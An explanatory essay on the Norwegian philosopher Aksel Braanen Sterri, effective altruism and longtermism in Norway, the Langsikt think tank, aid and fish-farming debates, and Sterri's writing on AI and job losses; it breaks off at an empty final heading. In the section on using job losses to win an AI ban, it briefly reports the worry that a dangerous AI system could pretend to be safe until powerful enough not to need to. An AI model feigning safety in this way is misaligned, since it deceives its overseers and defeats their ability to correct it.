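# Aksel Braanen Sterri and effective altruism in Norwegian public debate

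## Sterri, effective altruism and the Norwegian setting

Aksel Braanen Sterri is a Norwegian philosopher and former newspaper columnist who works at Langsikt (the Centre for Long-Term Policy), a think tank in Oslo. He writes mostly on applied ethics, including our duties in emergencies and pandemics and the morality of buying and selling things like kidneys. Some of this work is close to effective altruism, a project and movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to help others and carry them out. Langsikt's managing director, Eirik Mofoss, helped start the movement in Norway. The evidence that Sterri himself is a spokesman for it is weaker than these connections might suggest.

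### From party politics to philosophy

Sterri trained first as a political scientist. According to his *CV*, which runs to 2022, he took a bachelor's and a master's degree at the University of Oslo, finishing in 2012 with a thesis on the welfare state and happiness. He then spent a year as a trainee and analyst in the Norwegian Labour Party, while heading the think tank Progressiv, and two years as an adviser and editor at the Norwegian encyclopedia Store norske leksikon. In 2014 he published a book on how Labour could again become "the people's party" and edited an academic collection on global citizenship.

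Sterri joined Dagbladet, one of Norway's largest newspapers, as a full-time columnist and editorial writer in 2015, and edited its opinion page in 2016. He gave up the full-time job in 2017 when he began a doctorate in philosophy at Oslo, but kept a monthly column until 2021.

The thesis, *The ethics of delicate deals*, deals with what we owe to people who take part in "delicate market transactions", in the words of his profile at the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics. In articles from those years, Sterri argued that states should buy kidneys, that a ban on sex selection in India is unjustified, and that a welfare state is better than a basic income. He also wrote a prize-winning book on assisted dying with the philosopher Ole Martin Moen. His *Provokativ offentlig filosofi* (2018), about this kind of public philosophy, starts from a heated Norwegian debate the year before over a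 statement that people with Down's syndrome cannot live full lives, and from the wider quarrel that followed over what academics should say in public.

After his doctorate, Sterri held a post at OsloMet, a university in Oslo, and led a three-year project on the ethics of contagion, funded by the Research Council of Norway. He spent 2021–2022 in Oxford and moved to Harvard's Department of Government in 2022.

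Sterri later worked for the think tank Langsikt. A business directory page, Funnelfeedr's *SENTER FOR LANGSIKTIG POLITIKK AS*, lists him as *fagsjef*, roughly the head of its research and policy work, but such directories go out of date, so the exact title is provisional. The evidence that he has worked there is stronger. *Media & Impact*, a page by one of his co-authors, describes a consultation response on aquaculture that the two wrote for Langsikt, parts of which several parties included in a minority proposal in the Norwegian parliament in 2025.

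### How the movement came to the far future

The name "effective altruism" dates from 2012. According to Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?*, it came from people at Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities, and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. They were founding the Centre for Effective Altruism and wanted a phrase for what they were doing. They used it to mean working out how to do the most good with limited resources, and then acting on the answer.

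Much of effective altruism's appeal rests on the empirical claim that some charities do far more good than others with the same resources. *Effective altruism in depth*, an introduction on the movement's main website, says that some help 100 or even 1,000 times as many people. If that is right, the choice of charity can matter far more than the size of the gift, since 1,000 kroner to one charity does as much as 100,000 kroner to another that is a hundredth as effective. A donor who wants to help poor children, for example, would compare what a given sum achieves through malaria vaccines and through other programmes, and fund whichever saves the most lives, even if another cause feels closer to home.

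Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Most people would defend government spending to make nuclear war less likely by pointing to those alive today who might die. A longtermist would agree, but would also count the later generations who would never live if civilisation failed to recover. Strong longtermism holds that effects on the far future matter most in the most important decisions we face today. Someone can accept longtermism and still think that preventing malaria deserves public money just as much as preventing nuclear war, because of the children malaria kills this year. If the choice between the two programmes were one of those most important decisions, a strong longtermist would have to compare them mainly by their effects on the far future.

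The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, began to use the word "longtermism" in 2017. This is the account in an article on long-term policymaking that five members of Effective Altruism Norway wrote around the start of 2021. They also set out what MacAskill called a minimal definition, with three parts:

1. People who live in the future matter as much, morally, as people who live today.
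2. Society currently favours the living over those who come later.
3. We should act to correct this and help the long-run future go well.

Nothing in the list implies that the future matters *more* than the present. That conclusion requires further premises about how many people will live in the future and how far people today can predictably affect their lives.

Concern for the long-term future is older than the word "longtermism" and older than the name "effective altruism". The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, opened in 2005. Effective altruism was first known to the public for its focus on poverty and the treatment of animals, the two causes closely associated with the philosopher Peter Singer, but concern for the long-term future was part of the movement almost from the start. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of effective altruism* dates Singer's TED talk on effective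 altruism to May 2013, the same month Nick Beckstead submitted his doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*. The Global Priorities Institute opened at Oxford in 2018, and by 2020 longtermism took up one of the two sections of its research agenda.

Effective altruists ask where resources do the most good and leave the cause open. They hold that a child matters no less for living far from the donor, and many say the same about an animal's species. By the same reasoning, it seems that a person's date of birth should not matter either. If it does not, the number of possible future people can outweigh every other consideration, so risks that could end civilisation become a higher priority.

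Prediction is the weak point of longtermism, because nobody can check an effect on the thirtieth century the way a donor can check whether a vaccine programme worked. The Norwegian article divides this worry into uncertainty about what a good society would look like and uncertainty about how to bring one about. Longtermists also disagree about timing. Those who think the coming decades are unusually decisive want to spend money and political influence now, while those who think our century is an ordinary one would rather save and build influence for later.

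### Effective altruism in Norway

Effective Altruism Norway is a small membership association founded in 2017. *Don't panic about democracy in EA*, a post about how the association works, reports that it has 300 paying members, more than 1,000 other supporters, a little over three full-time staff and a yearly budget of about 3.8 million kroner. Anyone aged 15 or over who supports its goals can join, and members elect the board at an annual assembly. The donation platform Gi Effektivt ("Give Effectively") reaches many more people. It has raised 110 million kroner since 2016, and 17 per cent of Norwegians recognise its name.

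Eirik Mofoss has been the public face of effective altruism in Norway. In *Eirik Mofoss named "Young leader of the year" in Norway*, Jørgen Ljønes calls him a co-founder of the Norwegian movement and reports that he gives away a fifth of his income. Ljønes runs Gi Effektivt and is himself a co-founder, so he is a sympathetic source, but the newspaper Morgenbladet describes Mofoss in much the same way, as a pioneer of a sometimes controversial school of thought.

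The article by the five members is a Norwegian attempt to turn longtermism into policy. They divide the work into three layers. The bottom layer is research on what longtermism means and what a good society is. The middle layer is institutional reform, so that officials have the skills, motives and opportunity to plan ahead. The top layer is measures that benefit future generations directly. Most of the detail concerns the middle layer. Short election cycles reward quick results, later governments can undo what earlier ones did, and the media want immediate reactions. The five members recommend countering these pressures with forecasting, planning for several scenarios, and "red teaming", in which a group looks for weaknesses in a plan before it fails in practice. They cite Norway's 1991 carbon tax as a sign that politicians can sometimes act for the long term.

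They write that philosophers may look thousands of years ahead, but that people who try to influence policy, themselves included, usually think 20 to 30 years ahead. Over that period, a longtermist differs fairly little from a conscientious civil servant, because few people need a theory about the far future to want a pension system or a power grid that still works in 2050.

### Langsikt

The company behind Langsikt dates from 30 May 2023. *SENTER FOR LANGSIKTIG POLITIKK AS* reproduces its register entry, which gives its purpose as developing and promoting policy ideas for a better and safer future for "nåværende og fremtidige generasjoner" (present and future generations). It pays no dividends and is independent of the political parties. The stated purpose ranks neither present nor future generations above the other, so a person could support it without being a longtermist in any demanding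 sense.

Mofoss helped found the think tank Langsikt and runs it. He previously advised the Conservative Party's parliamentary group, so Langsikt has drawn on people from both sides of Norwegian politics. He also chairs Gi Effektivt, according to Norway Summit's *Eirik Mofoss*.

Langsikt works on a mix of subjects. Raabe (2025), a senior adviser there, lists his field in *CV* as AI and other emerging technologies. Langsikt has also published on the welfare of farmed fish. Before the 2025 general election, Green Social Thought reported that Langsikt was among the organisations that set up a citizens' panel on what Norway should do with its wealth. Langsikt also works on foreign aid, and Open Philanthropy's *Langsikt Norwegian aid policy work* describes a grant for that purpose.

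Langsikt provoked the most debate over aid. Mofoss had worked for two years at Norad, the directorate that manages more than half of Norway's aid budget of around 50 billion kroner. He resigned early in 2024 and attacked Norwegian aid policy in an interview with Morgenbladet. Langsikt's *Norwegian aid debate spring 2024* (2024) reprints the interview and the replies in English. Norway aims to give about one per cent of its national income in aid. The government had counted its civilian support for Ukraine towards this target, and Mofoss said that this in effect took the money from poor people in Africa. In 2023 Ukraine received 7.9 billion kroner, and all the African countries together received 10.2 billion.

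The development minister, Anne Beathe Tvinnereim, flatly denied it. She said the aid budget had grown with national income, and that support for the rest of the world had risen by more than two billion kroner between 2022 and 2024. She and Mofoss could both be right about the sums, because they use different baselines. Tvinnereim compares the budget with that of earlier years in nominal kroner, so the increase is smaller after inflation. Mofoss compares it with what the same one per cent would have bought if the money for Ukraine had come from somewhere else. The second comparison is the relevant one for someone who thinks in terms of the best available use of each krone.

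They also disagreed about who should decide. Tvinnereim said the interview made it sound as if Mofoss wanted rule by experts, and that she had sat through countless meetings in which specialists in health, education and farming fought over whose field mattered most. Mofoss answered her in an op-ed that May, comparing aid to an emergency room where politicians may set the goals but the doctor chooses the treatment. Norad's director, Bård Vegar Solhjell, took a position between them. He wanted professionals to have more say over means, but thought that choosing between goals such as cutting emissions and reducing poverty in Africa was a question of values with no expert answer.

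Solhjell's distinction is relevant to effective altruism as a whole. Comparing two malaria programmes is a technical job, and the emergency room is a fair analogy for it. But effective altruists also compare whole causes, as Mofoss did when he said that a new malaria vaccine should be the top priority globally. Defending such a ranking requires moral premises as well as data, and a minister is entitled to dispute the premises.

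### Sterri's own relation to the movement

The arguments about aid are Mofoss's, and a colleague's opinions are poor evidence of Sterri's. Neither Sterri's CV nor his Oxford profile mentions effective altruism or longtermism, but this proves little, since academics seldom list a movement on a CV. He is more likely to have taken a stand in his six years of newspaper columns. Without a statement from Sterri himself, with a known date and source, there is no good ground for calling him an effective altruist or a longtermist, or for saying that he rejects either label.

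The five members of Effective Altruism Norway do, however, thank Sterri and Mofoss among the nine people who gave them feedback and guidance on their article. So by about 2021, two years before Langsikt existed, Sterri was in touch with Norwegians who were trying to bring longtermism into policy, and they valued his comments. We can't infer from the acknowledgement whether he agreed with them, since people also ask critics to read their drafts. His later work for Langsikt is a stronger tie because it suggests that he finds its purpose worth his time, though that purpose leaves open how much weight the far future should get.

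His research interests also overlap with the movement's. In 2022 Sterri listed unfinished papers on a tax on animal suffering, on how economists should value the lives of animals, and on a global auction to redistribute vaccines, and he had written a blog post about AI that April. Effective altruists care about all of these subjects. But one would expect someone who works on both ethics and economics to write about taxes, prices and auctions, whatever he thinks of the movement. His work comes closest to the movement's founding arguments in *The Ethics of Emergencies* (2021), a paper with Moen on what we owe to strangers in acute danger.

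## What we owe to strangers in need

In 1972 Peter Singer asked his readers to imagine a child drowning in a shallow pond. A passer-by could wade in and save the child, and would only get their clothes muddy. Nearly everyone thinks the passer-by must do it. Singer argued that people in rich countries have the same duty to people dying of poverty abroad, because they too could save lives by giving up things that matter far less. Much of effective altruism grew from this argument.

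How much people would have to give up is an empirical question. In *Uviljen til å redde liv* ("The unwillingness to save lives"), the Norwegian psychologist Straume, writing in 2023, put the cost of preventing one child's death from malaria at about 40,000 kroner. He took the number from a 2022 analysis by the American charity evaluator GiveWell, which revises its estimates, so the figure may well be different today. Straume concedes that 40,000 kroner is a lot to ask, but points out that people spend as much on a sofa set or a holiday. He also cites an estimate that the average Norwegian gives 300 kroner a year to international aid. At that rate, one person would need more than 130 years to give enough to save one child.

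### Two cases with the same price

In *The ethics of emergencies* (online 2020, *Philosophical Studies* 2021), Sterri and Moen compare a rescue and a donation that cost the same. In their version of the pond case, the rescuer ruins clothes, a phone and a laptop that cost about $3,000 to replace. The donation is $3,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation, which they assume will save one life. Most people still think the rescue is a duty and the donation is generous but optional. Ignorance of the price doesn't explain the difference, since most people think saving a life costs much less than it does, and give little anyway.

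Suppose a woman carrying 40,000 kroner's worth of belongings saves a child from drowning in a pond one morning. That evening she reads that the 40,000 kroner in her savings account would prevent a child's death from malaria. Does she have to give it?

Singer and the American philosopher Peter Unger would say yes. In their view, we ought to help whenever we can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, whether or not the situation is an emergency. The drowning child only makes the duty easier to see. If the woman feels less moved in the evening than in the morning, that is a failing in her motivation, and her duty is as strong as before. The next 40,000 kroner would save another child, as Straume notes, so the duty doesn't stop with one gift. Singer has argued that we should give until giving more would reduce our own wellbeing as much as it would increase the recipient's.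 Unger thinks it is seriously wrong to keep more than a small part of one's wealth while others live in extreme poverty.

This view also has odd results in emergencies. Sterri and Moen adapt a case from the philosopher Larry Temkin, in which you are on your way to sell a Rolex worth 120,000 kroner and donate the money, which will save three children from malaria at 40,000 kroner each. You see a child drowning and have no time to take the watch off before you dive in. Nobody is watching, so walking on will not weaken a useful norm. If only the number of lives counts, you should walk on, and most people find that appalling.

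Philosophers such as Temkin, Frances Kamm and Jeremy Waldron hold instead that emergencies are morally special. They then have to explain why. Waldron's answer is roughly that the victim is there in front of you. But if you saw an accident through a camera a thousand miles away, and could help just as easily, you would still seem to have a duty to help. Others say that there is a limit to what morality can demand of us. Sterri and Moen respond with Unger's case of a man who can save a child from a runaway trolley only by diverting it into his uninsured Bugatti, in which he has invested his life savings. It seems he has to do it. And if there were a cap on what we owe in total, a large enough donation to charity would entitle you to walk past a drowning child.

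### Emergency norms as insurance

Sterri and Moen begin their own account by asking why we need emergency norms, the common moral rules that require us to help people in sudden, acute danger. People meet some needs on their own, like getting dressed, and others through trade, like haircuts and car repairs. Insurance suits large losses that are rare and unpredictable. If thieves take one car in a hundred each year and a new car costs $10,000, a hundred owners can pay $100 each and replace the stolen one. Insuring against a dirty car would be pointless, because every car gets dirty and insured owners would take less care to keep theirs clean, a problem insurers call moral hazard.

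Sterri and Moen propose that emergency norms work as an informal insurance scheme for situations where people can't arrange help in advance, such as choking on food in a restaurant full of strangers. Everyone is covered, and in return everyone has to be willing to drop everything when someone else is in danger. The members have good reason to keep the scheme narrow. If it covered missed deadlines and headaches, we would spend our days helping one another, and people would be more careless about their deadlines.

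On this account, rescuing the child from the pond is the premium the woman owes to a shared insurance scheme. If she walked on, she would be free-riding on a scheme that also protects her own life. The malaria donation falls outside the scheme. The need for bed nets is predictable, anyone with money can meet it, and it will recur because the underlying problem is poverty. She may still have a duty of beneficence (a general duty to do good), and Sterri and Moen allow that this might require her to donate a substantial part of her income. But others would be right to condemn her much more harshly for leaving the child in the pond than for keeping her savings.

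The model also supports the ordinary answer about the Rolex, because any number of people can donate to charity while perhaps only one can reach the child, and because the scheme would collapse if "I was on my way to donate" were a valid excuse. It limits what we owe, too. If you come across an executive with a broken leg, you should drive him to hospital, but you don't have to drive him to his board meeting, even if the meeting is more important and the detour shorter, because the norms only require you to get him out of harm's way.

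The Bugatti case is harder for them, since a sensible insurance scheme would hardly require one member to give up everything he owns. Sterri and Moen admit that this may be too much to demand, and that their model doesn't depend on it. They still lean towards no upper limit on material losses, because rescuers shouldn't stop to calculate their losses while someone is dying, and because the community can repay them afterwards. They treat bodily sacrifice differently because nobody can give back a lost limb.

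Sterri and Moen explain why people have these norms, but they also need a reason to obey them. They find one in contractualism, which tells us to follow rules that reasonable people would agree to. Such people would accept a duty to help others in emergencies in return for being helped in their own. Rule-consequentialism, which tells us to follow the rules that would have the best results if everyone followed them, also supports the norms. They are harder to justify under act-consequentialism, the view of Singer and Unger, on which each act should aim at the best expected outcome. Sterri and Moen reply that we seldom know all the effects of what we do and tend to bend our calculations in our own favour, so an act-consequentialist should want extremely strong reasons before breaking an emergency norm. Even if someone did the right thing by driving past the pond, other people would be wise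 to blame her for it.

Sterri and Moen answer the objection that this is just rule-consequentialism by arguing that an act-consequentialist will still break the norm when the stakes are high and the facts are clear enough. They write that letting one child drown here and now "would arguably be the right thing to do" if it would save a thousand faraway people over the next year. So on the act-consequentialist version of their account, saving enough people can still justify breaking the norm, and the insurance scheme only raises the number needed.

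### How far this departs from effective altruism

Sterri and Moen conclude that our demanding duties in emergencies are no evidence of equally demanding duties outside them. This seriously weakens Singer's pond example as an argument for giving. But Singer also relies on the general principle that we should prevent very bad things when we can do so without sacrificing anything comparably important. Someone who finds that principle independently convincing can accept the informal insurance model and still think that the woman has to give away her savings. The model explains why we blame people more for ignoring a drowning child than for not giving to charity, but Sterri and Moen leave open how much we should give.

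The model is weakest on who belongs to the scheme. A small child can't rescue anyone, and a tourist may never be around to return the favour, yet we owe both of them a rescue. A contractualist can include them by asking what people would agree to if they didn't know who they were going to be. But someone who didn't know whether she would be born in Oslo or in a malarial part of Africa would also want cover against malaria. Sterri and Moen can reply that institutions are the better way to provide it, since nobody could function as a parent or a colleague in a permanent emergency. That is plausible where institutions work, but where they fail, a great deal depends on how strong the duty of beneficence is.

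The paper is compatible with effective altruism as a project, since one can look for the best ways to help others without believing that a donation is as obligatory as a rescue. Sterri and Moen accept that money can save lives at a known price, and they do not think that distance in itself excuses anyone from helping. They disagree with Singer's and Unger's more demanding morality, or at least with the use of emergencies to support it.

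### The aid budget

The aid budget is Norway's main institution for meeting predictable needs abroad. When Sterri's colleague Eirik Mofoss attacked it in 2024, the headlines were about Ukraine, but he complained more generally that officials and ministers refused to discuss opportunity costs, meaning what the same money could have achieved elsewhere. In the interview that Langsikt reprints, he gave the example of a research ship that surveys fish stocks in African waters and will cost the aid budget a billion kroner over five years. He said evaluations indicated that it reduced neither poverty nor hunger. He would rather spend several billion on rolling out R21, a new malaria vaccine. At 40,000 kroner per life saved, the ship's billion would save 25,000 children if the price stayed the same at that scale, which is far from certain.

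Tvinnereim, the development minister, answered that seven decades of aid had taught Norway that there is no simple answer to what is optimal. She said that good projects depend on knowledge of the country and on local partners, and that her priority, food security, affects everything from nutrition to migration. She saw nothing wrong with aid that also serves Norway's interests. Her reply is a good one for programmes with many effects that nobody can measure on one scale, but it is less convincing for programmes that fail at their own stated goals, as Mofoss alleged the ship did.

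Mofoss also wanted aid officials to answer a fixed set of questions about the alternatives before they commit large sums, as a rule requires almost everywhere else in the Norwegian state. In the summer of 2024, the foreign ministry allowed Norad, the aid directorate, to adopt parts of the rule, but Bakken and Thomsen (2025), in *Hvordan prioritere bedre i bistanden?* ("How to prioritise better in aid?"), found it unclear whether the changes were in place.

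According to a Langsikt analysis cited by Bakken and Thomsen, the share of Norwegian aid that goes to poverty reduction and development has never been lower. Traditional aid makes up only a little over half of the 2026 budget. The United States, which used to provide about a third of the world's aid, has closed most of its aid programmes. In *Vi må tenke nytt om bistandsprosenten* ("We must rethink the aid percentage"), Mæstad (2025) asked whether it was not indecent for Norway to spend so much of what it should share on its own security. Mæstad, an aid researcher in Bergen, also wrote an op-ed with Mofoss and others that year, so he is hardly neutral.

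Bakken and Thomsen work for Civita, another think tank, on a project that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) supports. They want the government to shift 30 per cent of Norwegian aid from the least to the most effective programmes over four years. They would test each programme against a benchmark, such as cash transfers to poor people, and end funding for any that can't beat it. They would apply the test only within a category, such as fighting poverty or promoting human rights, and let politicians choose between categories. Their proposal is more modest than Mofoss's claim that one vaccine should come first globally, and it gives Tvinnereim less to object to.

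The main texts in the 2024 exchange are an op-ed by Mofoss and interviews with Mofoss, Tvinnereim and the head of Norad. Sterri wrote none of them. In his paper with Moen, he favours relying on institutions to meet chronic needs, but both sides could agree with that.

### Farmed fish

Sterri and a co-author wrote two texts on farmed fish for Langsikt, both listed on the co-author's page, *Media & Impact*. One is a 2024 report, "Beneath the Surface", on the crisis in Norwegian salmon farming and possible solutions. The other is the consultation response on aquaculture that part of the 2025 minority proposal was based on. The co-author does not say which parties made the proposal or which parts of the response they used, so it is unclear which of Sterri's recommendations were included. The same co-author later wrote a Langsikt note on gene technology and fish welfare with Sigrid Bratlie rather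 than Sterri.

Cost-effectiveness matters here because a fish farmer can make money even when many of the fish die. Norway regulates the industry's growth mainly according to the spread of salmon lice, a parasite, and farmers have responded with mechanical treatments that injure the fish. Dyrevernalliansen, an animal welfare organisation, told a parliamentary committee in 2025 that farmers can profit from treating fish that are already weak, as long as enough of them survive and grow to a higher slaughter weight. It pointed to a proposal to let farms with low mortality grow and make farms with high mortality cut back. Veterinærforeningen, the veterinary association, also wanted growth to depend on measured health and welfare, with fewer detailed rules.

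Most parties agreed in principle. In Stortinget's committee report on animal welfare, *Innstilling fra næringskomiteen om Dyrevelferd*, a majority that included the Conservatives and the Progress Party called for stricter welfare requirements for farmed fish and criticised the government for ordering new studies where existing knowledge was good enough. The same two parties also joined Labour and the Centre Party in a statement that stressed jobs and profitability.

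The government's white paper on aquaculture then proposed a levy linked to mortality and quotas for the release of lice larvae. According to the Norwegian Veterinary Institute, a majority in parliament backed the general direction but postponed the most far-reaching measures until further studies were complete. Six parties set out the terms on 5 June 2025 in Stortinget's *Avtale mellom Arbeiderpartiet, Høyre, Senterpartiet, Fremskrittspartiet, Sosialistisk Venstreparti og Venstre*. They asked the government to start work on reducing mortality towards 5 per cent and to bring the new system back to parliament during 2026. They also promised not to form other majorities that would challenge the deal. The proposal that drew on Sterri's response probably belonged to this round, and if so, it had little chance of passing.

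A levy on dead fish makes the farmer pay for some of the harm and lets him find the cheapest way to reduce it. It resembles the tax on animal suffering that was the subject of one of Sterri's unfinished papers in 2022. He may well favour such a levy, but the resemblance doesn't prove it. His theory of emergencies doesn't settle the matter either, because a salmon can't do its share of the rescuing. The stronger argument for protecting the fish is that people are harming them, not just failing to help them.

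Norwegian fish farms produced more than 200,000 tonnes more in 2025 than in 2024, the largest yearly rise since 1980. *Fish health challenges just won't go away*, a Fish Farmer article on fish farming's 2026 risk report, still lists poor fish welfare among the industry's biggest obstacles.

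## The case for giving priority to global catastrophic risks

The drowning child and the child with malaria are both alive today. A global catastrophic risk, such as an engineered pandemic, a nuclear war or an AI system that nobody can control, also threatens people alive today, but it could determine whether anyone lives in later centuries. This gives two arguments for spending money to reduce these risks, one about people alive today and one about future generations, and someone can accept one without the other.

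### Present people and future people

The first argument is based on the interests of people now alive. A catastrophe could kill billions of them, so making it even slightly less likely may be worth a great deal. The second, longtermist argument is based on the number of people who may live later if humanity survives. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) develop this argument in *The case for strong longtermism*, where they discuss the size of the future separately from our power to affect it.

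The two arguments can give very different results, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a government has a billion kroner, enough to save 25,000 people from malaria. If it spends the money on preventing extinction instead, it lowers the probability that everyone dies this century by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that saves 8,000 lives on average (8 billion × 1/1,000,000), fewer than spending the money on malaria would. Now suppose that a trillion people will live later if humanity survives. A millionth of a trillion is a million, so preventing extinction is then worth about forty times as many lives as fighting malaria.

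The result depends heavily on both guesses. If the billion kroner lowered the risk by five in a million, it would be worth 40,000 present lives, more than spending it on malaria would save, even without counting future people. If there were only a one per cent chance of the trillion people ever living, they would add just 10,000 to the original 8,000, and spending on malaria would again save more lives. The calculation also treats a life that never begins as a loss comparable to a death, which many people reject. The second argument would also add little to the first for catastrophes that left the long-term future largely intact, such as a pandemic that killed 800 million people but from which civilisation recovered.

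Both arguments have been made in Norway. William MacAskill lectured in Oslo after publishing *What We Owe the Future*, and according to Agenda Magasin's *Agenda i Aulaen*, he urged people to act today to save future generations from the threat of AI. Tore Wig, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, used the first argument in an interview with the broadcaster NRK (Kræmer and Rønning, 2026, *KI-toppsjefar fryktar utviklinga*, "AI chiefs fear the development"). He thought it unlikely that AI would end human civilisation, but said that anyone who learned they had a 10 per cent chance of getting cancer next year should take it seriously.

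Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. If he is anywhere near right, the case for acting doesn't depend on future generations, because a 10 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths. The second argument, which counts future generations, matters most when the risk is small or very hard to reduce. It also matters less over the 20 to 30 years that the members of Effective Altruism Norway were considering, because most of the people who will be alive then are already alive.

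### Sterri on work, disease and carbon

Sterri's first text on AI is about ordinary people's income and power. In *AI and the Transition Paradox*, an essay from April 2022 on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, he accepts for the sake of argument the common prediction that AI will become better and cheaper than humans at most tasks, though he thinks people should challenge it. He then asks what could replace work as a source of income and meaning, which he calls the easy question. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had proposed taxing companies and property to pay everyone a basic income, and Sterri finds the model attractive. Pensioners already live on something similar, and they report being happier than people in work.

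Sterri finds it plausible that workers had to fight for health, education and social insurance, helped by strikes, full employment and the elites' fear of revolution after 1917. He finds this more convincing than the psychologist Steven Pinker's view that countries spend more on these things as they grow richer. On Sterri's account, the more workers AI replaces, the more they need new institutions and the less power they have to demand them. Unemployment would push down wages, weaken the unions and shrink the tax base. The unemployed could still vote, but they might blame immigrants or lose faith in politics. Sterri doubts that democracy would be safe once nobody needed ordinary people as workers or soldiers. He concludes that AI should be developed by and for workers, so that it increases their productivity and their control over production.

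Sterri wrote this essay for readers of an academic ethics blog, and he argues from the interests of people now alive and their children. His argument would be just as strong if humanity had only a century left. He calls the bad outcome "dystopian", but he is worried about poverty and powerlessness and does not discuss extinction.

His research project on infectious disease is closer to the usual list of catastrophic risks. His CV on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, gives its title as "Ethics of Contagion: How We Should Respond to the Spread of Infectious Diseases". The Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics describes it as also covering non-infectious diseases, and the description mentions neither worst-case pandemics nor future people. The project is weak evidence that Sterri gives catastrophes priority, because someone can study what we owe each other during an epidemic without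 having a view on how much a government should spend to prevent the next one.

Sterri mentioned future generations in a talk on the climate effects of AI at the Norwegian research institute SINTEF in September 2023. His slides, *Bærekraftig maskinlæring* (2023) ("Sustainable machine learning"), introduced him as *fagsjef* at the newly founded Langsikt. AI then used about 0.2 per cent of the world's power, and Sterri compared four ways to decide which uses are acceptable. A rule that AI must be climate neutral would forbid a system that cured cancer but added to emissions. Sterri preferred a carbon tax supplemented by green subsidies. Under the tax, the market would find the useful projects, and their usefulness would be measured by what people are willing to pay for them, including an estimate for future generations.

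The proposal counts future people in the way economists usually do when they price carbon, and it does not rest on how many of them there may be. Sterri added that there are independent reasons to control the most powerful AI models, though the slides do not list them. He suggested that officials might assess such models by their benefit to society, as they assess projects in the National Transport Plan, which would let them stop projects with a considerable risk of serious harm. No Norwegian newspaper article or interview in which Sterri discusses extinction has surfaced.

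### Using job losses to win a ban

Sterri addressed human extinction in *Automation and its Discontents* (2025), written with Peder Skjelbred for the journal *Philosophy of AI*. They respond to the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, who argue that humanity may need a permanent ban on advanced AI research to survive. The three philosophers worry that ordinary safety work could backfire, because if engineers prevent small accidents, the public won't see the danger or support a ban. They suggest it might therefore be better to let accidents happen and use them to build support.

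Sterri and Skjelbred accept that prevention could backfire, but they doubt that it is morally acceptable to let others come to serious harm for the sake of a ban that might never come and might prove unnecessary. They also doubt that such harm would lead to a ban. If an AI system killed a few people, companies could blame a technical fault that they can fix. After an accident that nearly ended humanity, it might be too late to act. There may also be no warning at all, because a dangerous system could pretend to be safe until it was powerful enough not to need to.

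They propose to use anger about lost jobs instead. It would work roughly like this:

1. AI replaces workers quickly in many sectors and countries, or people come to expect that it will.
2. Finding new work takes time, and some people give up on retraining because they expect AI to take the next job as well.
3. Unions, and perhaps small businesses and employers' organisations that also stand to lose, join forces across borders.
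4. They demand that governments sign and enforce a ban on the most advanced AI research.

The plan depends on speed, because if jobs disappear gradually, politicians can calm discontent with small concessions, and workers may blame themselves for not learning new skills. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that people who want a ban might, for a time, have to support faster automation and oppose measures that soften it, such as labour protections, taxes on AI and a universal basic income, which Sterri found attractive in 2022.

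Sterri and Skjelbred acknowledge that their plan is dangerous. Skilled people without work might use AI to commit atrocities. Unemployment could bring authoritarians to power, and they would be less likely to cooperate on a ban. International tension could make nuclear war more likely. The plan also requires some campaigners to speed up automation while others organise the people it harms, and it could collapse if the public found out. Sterri and Skjelbred still think slowing automation down would be worse. They doubt that anyone could build a coalition before workers feel threatened. A ban on using AI would not stop companies from developing it, so very powerful systems would arrive all at once if the ban later ended.

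Another objection is that AI may become dangerous before it has taken enough jobs. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that advanced models are so expensive that companies must show investors useful products along the way. They count a pause that gives safety researchers more time as a ban, and they would much prefer reliably safe AI to a permanent halt.

In a footnote, Sterri and Skjelbred take the goal of avoiding existential catastrophe for granted and decline to judge whether any strategy is right all things considered. They are writing for philosophers and safety researchers who already share the goal, so Sterri uses neither argument for reducing catastrophic risk here. But the choice of argument would matter a great deal to the people who lose their jobs. If a trillion future lives are at stake, a slightly better chance of survival justifies almost any amount of unemployment. If only people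 now alive count, someone has to show that the plan lowers the risk enough to justify the unemployment it causes.

### Would displaced workers demand a ban?

The doubts in this part are an outside assessment, and come neither from Sterri and Skjelbred nor from a published reply to them.

People who lose their income usually want it replaced. A translator who loses her job to AI might well prefer a generous basic income to a treaty on AI research, particularly if the treaty only freezes the technology at the level that replaced her. Governments would also find it easier to offer her money, since they can do so without waiting for China or the United States. Technology leaders have already begun to make such offers. In *KI kan bli historiens største forskjells-maskin* ("AI could become history's greatest inequality machine"), Buer (2026) warns Norwegian readers to be afraid when these leaders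 tempt people with socialism.

Langsikt's own advice points towards redistribution. It commissioned 15 experts to write Ten AI Commandments, modelled on the ten principles Norway adopted for its oil in 1971. The first is that Norway must adapt its welfare, taxes and ownership so that the benefits of AI are shared broadly. Others call for better access to data, more AI research and a competitive AI industry. None of the ten, as summarised in the Association of Nordic Engineers' interview *Can we still shape the future of AI?*, mentions extinction or a halt to development. Langsikt's director, Eirik Mofoss, said in the same interview that resistance alone is not a viable strategy for unions, and that they should negotiate over how employers introduce AI and share the gains. If unions succeed in this, they will remove much of the anger that Sterri and Skjelbred want to use.

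Sterri's 2022 essay raises a further difficulty. He argued there that workers lose their power as AI replaces them, because they can no longer stop production by striking. The later plan depends on workers being able to force a worldwide ban after AI has replaced many of them. The two ideas are compatible only if workers act early, while they fear for their jobs but still have them. Sterri and Skjelbred allow for this by saying that the expectation of job losses may be enough, but this period could be short.

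Their moral defence of the plan is also shaky. They argue that using automation is less objectionable than using accidents, since we generally let firms replace workers with machines, largely because nearly everyone gains in the long run. But a campaigner who speeds up automation to provoke a ban intends to stop the technology before most of those gains arrive. If she also opposes compensating the workers, she can hardly appeal to the usual justification for letting them bear the loss.

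### Warnings in 2026

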